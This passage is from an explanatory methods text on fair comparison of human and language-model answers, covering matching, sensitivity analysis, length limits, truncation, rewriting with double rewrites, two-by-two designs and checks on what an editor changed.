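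Suppose judges approve 70% of the model's answers and 50% of the human answers overall, but 60% of each among the third of answers that overlap in style. This tie could arise even if style does not explain the model's whole 20-point lead. The machine-like human answers may come from the most thorough specialists, and the human-like model answers may be brief because the model had little information to give. The tie applies only to that third of the answers and doesn't describe what a patient would usually receive from either side.

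Some human texts that resemble model output may also have been partly written by a model. Colando and colleagues found that students' reports have moved towards the style of language models since 2024. For example, the verb "underscore" never appeared in the reports from 2021 and 2022, but it appeared 35 times in those from 2024 and 2025. If some people in a human baseline used AI, trimming would tend to keep their texts and drop those of people who wrote unaided, so the comparison would partly be between a model and people who used one.

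Readers can learn little from a range of propensity scores about which texts remain. A rule such as "answers of 100 to 200 words with no headings" is easier to understand, and readers can decide whether those are the answers they care about.

Requiring a close counterpart for every text may also be stricter than necessary. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of deaths from severe sepsis, describes a looser standard called interpolation overlap. If the model's answer is 150 words long and the human answers are 100 and 200, no human answer is close in length, but researchers can estimate approval at 150 words from the two human answers. This assumes that approval changes smoothly with length. Even the looser standard is hard to meet when the comparison involves many features.

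### Sensitivity to what nobody measured

Any pairs that remain can still differ in ways the researchers did not measure. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large such a difference would have to be to change the conclusion. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recommends Rosenbaum's tutorial on sensitivity analysis for matched studies. His approach uses a number called Γ (gamma).

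Suppose a human answer and a model answer match on every measured feature, but one has a warmer tone, which nobody recorded. Γ is the upper limit on the odds that the warmer answer is the model's. If Γ is 1, the warmer answer is equally likely to be the human's or the model's. If Γ is 1.5 and judges always choose the warmer answer, the model could win up to 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60% of the time from tone alone.

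Now suppose the model wins 65 of 100 matched pairs:

| Γ | Highest win rate that tone alone could produce | Chance of 65 or more wins at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 18% |

By the usual 5% standard, the model's lead survives a hidden difference with a Γ of 1.25 but not one of 1.5.

A Γ of 1.5 is not a demanding level for human and model texts. If a classifier can pick out the model's answer in 90% of the matched pairs, the features it uses give odds of nine to one. An analysis that allowed for a Γ of 9 would overturn any win rate below 90%. That is a worst case because it assumes judges choose entirely on those features, some of which, such as lexical diversity, matter to few readers.

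A more informative calculation also considers how much judges care:

part of the lead explained = (share of model answers with the feature − share of human answers with it) × effect of the feature on approval

If 80% of the model's matched answers are warm and 30% of the human ones are, warmth could explain a 15-point lead only if it raised approval by 30 points. Researchers can report the 30-point figure and let readers judge whether it is plausible. The calculation can't show whether the difference in warmth exists, or whether warmth is a distraction rather than part of a good answer.

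These methods apply only to the pairs that remain. Suppose 20% of the answers are comparable, and among them judges approve the model's answers 10 percentage points more often than the human ones. The other 80% are half human and half from the model, and judges approve 50% of those human answers and 70% of those model answers. These answers have no counterparts from the other source with the same features, so each missing approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Across all the answers, the model's lead at equal features could be anywhere from −30 to +50 points. Narrowing that range would require assumptions about how judges would rate the missing answers.

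## Rewriting outputs instead of matching them

If no specialist wrote an answer as long as the model's, researchers can ask for one, or edit the existing answers until both sides are similar in length and style. They then don't have to guess how judges would have rated a longer specialist answer, but the new answers may differ from the originals in content as well as form.

### Word limits set in advance

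The simplest approach is to give the model and the human authors the same word limit before they write. The comparison then estimates the controlled direct effect of authorship at that length, with each author free to choose what to include. Unlike matching, this keeps every author in the comparison, including specialists who would normally write only a line or two.

The limit also changes the task. A specialist who usually writes 60 words may pad an answer to reach 150, and a model that usually writes 300 has to decide what to leave out. The comparison then measures how well each writes at 150 words, which may not reflect how much each knows.

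A maximum word count may not make the answers equal in length. In the comparison of advice about medicines in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, about three quarters of the physicians' answers had 125 words or fewer, and about three quarters of the chatbot's had 122 or more. A maximum of 125 words would have shortened most of the chatbot's answers and left most of the physicians' unchanged. A range, such as 120 to 150 words, would constrain both sets of answers.

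Authors may also respond differently to the same length target. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, set targets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters for three versions of a model. At the 800-character target, one version wrote a median of 620 characters and another wrote 1,062. Han compared the versions by assigned target because grouping responses by actual length could have introduced post-treatment bias.

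The aim was to find out why a version trained to write briefly gave fewer warnings about investment risk. Without length targets, it gave them about 22 percentage points less often than the original model. With targets, the gap was 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and too small to distinguish from zero at 100 and 200. Length was therefore enough to reproduce most of the gap. A regression that adjusted for length had reversed the gap instead, and Han rejected that result as over-adjustment. (Han's records can't confirm which version produced which responses about investments, so these results are less secure than the rest of the study.)

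### Cutting finished texts short

Truncation cuts the longer answer to about the length of the other, usually at the end of a sentence. The comparison then estimates how judges would respond if they saw only the opening of the longer answer. This is appropriate for a messaging system that cuts off long replies, but it is a poor substitute for a word limit, because an author who knew about the limit would have put the most important points first.

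Another part of Han's study shows what truncation can remove, although Han was preparing training data rather than answers for judges. Han trained a model on 519 short responses that a program had rewritten in a new style. The model then became slightly more willing to answer ambiguous questions about social groups, for which the correct answer was "unknown". Either the short length or the new style could have caused this change. To separate the two, Han trained some copies of the model on the original long responses and others on the openings of those responses, cut to the length of the short ones.

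| Training responses | Average change in how often the model answered |
|---|---|
| Original, long | −1.53 points |
| Original, cut short | −0.49 points |
| Rewritten, short | +0.82 points |

The truncated responses gave a result between the other two, so neither length nor style alone explained the difference. Truncation also reduced the share of responses with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5% and the share with clarifying questions from 33.7% to 8.7%, because responses tended to open with a definite answer and qualify it later. The truncated responses therefore matched the rewritten ones in length but differed from the originals in both length and caution.

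Han tried to fix this with short responses that kept the hedges and questions. The effect ranged from −2.5 to +1.7 points across three training runs, which was too unstable to support a conclusion. These responses also ended with a question more often than the others, so even this version changed more than Han intended.

In a preference test, truncation could likewise delete a model's closing advice on when to seek urgent care and make the model look careless.

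### Rewriting both answers in one style

Researchers can also have one editor, usually a language model, rewrite both answers in the same style. With wording and layout held constant, any remaining difference should come from content. This suits a study of whether the model knows more than the specialists, but it removes any real benefit of clear writing from the comparison. A common style may also help with blinding, because it would remove some of the clues that an answer is AI-written. Evaluators in the study of medicines correctly identified at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers as AI-written.

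Rewriting an output risks changing its content too. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, had four models edit 163 physicians' replies to make them more empathetic while keeping their meaning. All the patients had undergone prostate cancer surgery. The original replies contained 934 medical facts, and the edited ones contained 1,194 to 1,429, depending on the model, an increase of 28% to 53%.

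After editing, replies under 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts on average, while those over 600 characters contained about as many as before. Human answers are often shorter than a model's, so this kind of editing would tend to add more to the human side. That would make the specialists look better informed than they were if the additions were correct, or worse if they were false. Urologists who reviewed one model's edits flagged 32 of the 163 for possible fabrications or inaccuracies, including 13 that added unrequested recommendations for follow-up care.

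Asking a model for empathy probably leads it to add more than asking it to remove headings. When Luo and colleagues asked for "extreme" empathy, the originals supported 78% of the facts in the edited replies, down from 91%. On a small set of general medical questions, stricter instructions raised the share of original facts that survived editing from 95% to 99%, and the share of facts in the edited replies that the originals supported from 89% to 93%.

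Even an instruction to make minimal changes may not be enough. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by three models given the same expert feedback, using 86 essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students made small, varied changes, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked only for minimal or grammatical edits. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

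Abdulhai and colleagues measured the direction of change with embeddings, which can reflect style as well as meaning, so a shift does not always mean that the essay's argument changed. But the results suggest that a model editor may alter human answers more than model answers, which may already be close to the editor's style.

Rewriting both outputs in the same style can also backfire when the judge is a language model. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge pairs of answers to questions about long passages, all with known correct answers. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose.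 They attribute this to the judge relying more on which answer it agreed with once the style was the same. Using a separate model to do the rewriting avoids giving both answers the judge's style, but it doesn't stop the judge from favoring the answer it agrees with.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of a rewrite

Suppose researchers want to know whether headings win votes. They ask a model to remove the headings from an answer, and it also corrects the spelling. Comparing the new version with the original would measure both changes at once. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice:

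1. Start with an answer that has headings.
2. Ask the model to remove the headings and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to put headings back into the new version and change nothing else.
4. Compare the scores of the two rewritten versions, leaving out the original.

Both rewritten versions have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out. For an answer y that has the feature, the estimated effect is:

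effect = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Here Re(y, 0) is y rewritten without the feature, Re(y, 1) is y rewritten with it, and R is the score. If the original lacks the feature, the model adds it first and then removes it. Averaging over many answers gives the effect of the feature.

Reber and colleagues designed the method for reward models, which score answers in place of human judges during language model training. To test it, they added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on its score. One review with typing errors scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after a language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 after the model rewrote it again to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two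 rewrites correctly suggests that it has no effect. As the researchers added more typing errors, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero, but those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the model's unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature or on the rest of the text.

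Spelling corrections probably meet the first condition, but changes in length may not. If a model adds a correct fact worth 5 points whenever it lengthens an answer, and adds no facts when it shortens one, those 5 points will look like an effect of length. This is a realistic concern, because Luo and colleagues found that short replies gained the most facts. The second condition would fail if, for example, headings helped only in answers without spelling mistakes. The estimate would then apply to the corrected answers but not to the originals.

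*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used the method with human judges. It included 100 double-rewritten pairs for each of five features, including length, list formatting and vagueness, and three people judged each pair. Reward models and model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, so an effect of formatting measured with a model judge may not hold for people. The study did not test whether the rewriting errors had cancelled out.

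*LIBERTy* (2026) raises a broader doubt about using language models to write alternative versions of a text. Explanations based on such versions did well in tests where people wrote the reference versions, because both people and models made minimal edits, but did badly when the references came from a process whose causes the researchers had specified. A specialist with ten more minutes might have thought of another reason for high glucose before breakfast, which neither a person nor a model could recover by lengthening the original answer.

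Double rewriting can only measure the effect of a feature, such as length, within each source. It can't measure the effect of authorship itself, because no rewrite turns a specialist's answer into the one the model would have given.

### A two-by-two design

Researchers can measure the effects of source and form together by randomly varying the form within each source. Suppose specialists and a model answer the same questions, and an editor rewrites every answer as about 150 words of plain text. Judges compare each version with the same reference answer from a third party. For each question, a judge sees only one of the four versions, chosen at random. The win rates against the reference are:

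| Source | Original form | Rewritten form | Form effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Model | 64% | 67% | +3 points |
| Source effect (model − human) | +24 points | +12 points | |

The model's answers lead by 24 points in their original form and by 12 after rewriting. The 24-point lead is the total effect of authorship. If the editor changed only the form, the 12-point lead is the controlled direct effect of authorship with form fixed at 150 words of plain text.

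The interaction is the difference between the two source effects, 12 − 24 = −12 points, or equivalently between the two form effects, 3 − 15 = −12. Rewriting helped the human answers by 12 points more than it helped the model's. The average source effect is 18 points and the average form effect is 9, but with an interaction this large, the averages describe neither the original answers nor the rewritten ones.

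An interaction also takes more data to estimate precisely than a simple difference does. With 400 independent judgments of each version, the 95% interval for the source effect in the original form would extend about 7 points either way, and the interval for the interaction would extend almost 10, from about −21.5 to −2.5.

These results could mean that the specialists' answers had good content but poor presentation, or that the editor added useful facts to short human answers. Having the editor write every answer in two forms, such as plain text and text with headings, would help distinguish these explanations, because both forms would contain the editor's usual corrections. The originals should stay in the study as a third form, since only they show the total effect of rewriting.

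*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a control that could help separate the effect of extra length from that of extra content. Reward models scored sentences with a "rather than" clause, with a neutral clause of the same length in its place, and with no clause. The neutral clause produced most of the gain over no clause, so the models mainly rewarded extra text, but the original clause still scored higher. A medical comparison could use the same control by showing judges an answer with a safety warning, with an equally long neutral sentence, or with neither.

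### Checking what the editor changed

A fact check should run in both directions. Luo and colleagues calculate two figures:

fact recall = original facts that the rewrite still supports ÷ all original facts

fact precision = rewritten facts that the original supports ÷ all rewritten facts

If an editor keeps nine of an answer's ten facts and adds three, recall is 90% and precision is 75% (nine of twelve). Recall alone would miss the additions. Luo and colleagues used Gemini to flag lost and added facts. Reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the facts flagged as lost and 83.6% of those flagged as added, so people should read the flagged cases.

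Simple programs can check some details with less effort. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared numbers, names and quotations before and after rewriting by 11 commercial tools that disguise AI-written text. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quotations. An open model kept at least 97% of numbers and names in government texts, but reworded most of the quotations despite an instruction to preserve them. The commercial tools are designed to evade detectors, so an editor chosen for accuracy might do better. The paper's program didn't check for additions or count the loss of a hedge such as "nearly", which can matter a great deal in medical advice.

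Human raters can catch changes that such programs miss. *PersonaFactory* (2026) asks them to answer "Does the rewrite preserve the meaning of the original?" on a scale from 1 to 5. For a comparison of people and models, raters should not know who wrote the answer or which version is the original. They should also report whether either version gives better advice, because a rewrite changes the meaning whether it corrects a wrong dose or introduces one. An average score of 4.8 could still hide a few dangerous errors. In Mahbub and Feng's study of 500 examples, people rated the original and synonym-swapped versions as equivalent in quality.

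Dropping the answers that fail these checks could cause post-treatment bias, so it is better to have the editor correct each failed rewrite until it passes.

Another check is to have a human editor rewrite both sides' answers without knowing who wrote them. A human editor may change less than a model does, since students in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues made only small revisions, though they were revising their own essays. Suppose that after human editing, the specialists' answers win 47% of the time and the model's win 66%. The model's lead is then 19 points, compared with 12 after the model's rewriting. If the fact check also shows that the model editor added more facts to the specialists' answers, those additions are a likely reason for the smaller lead.
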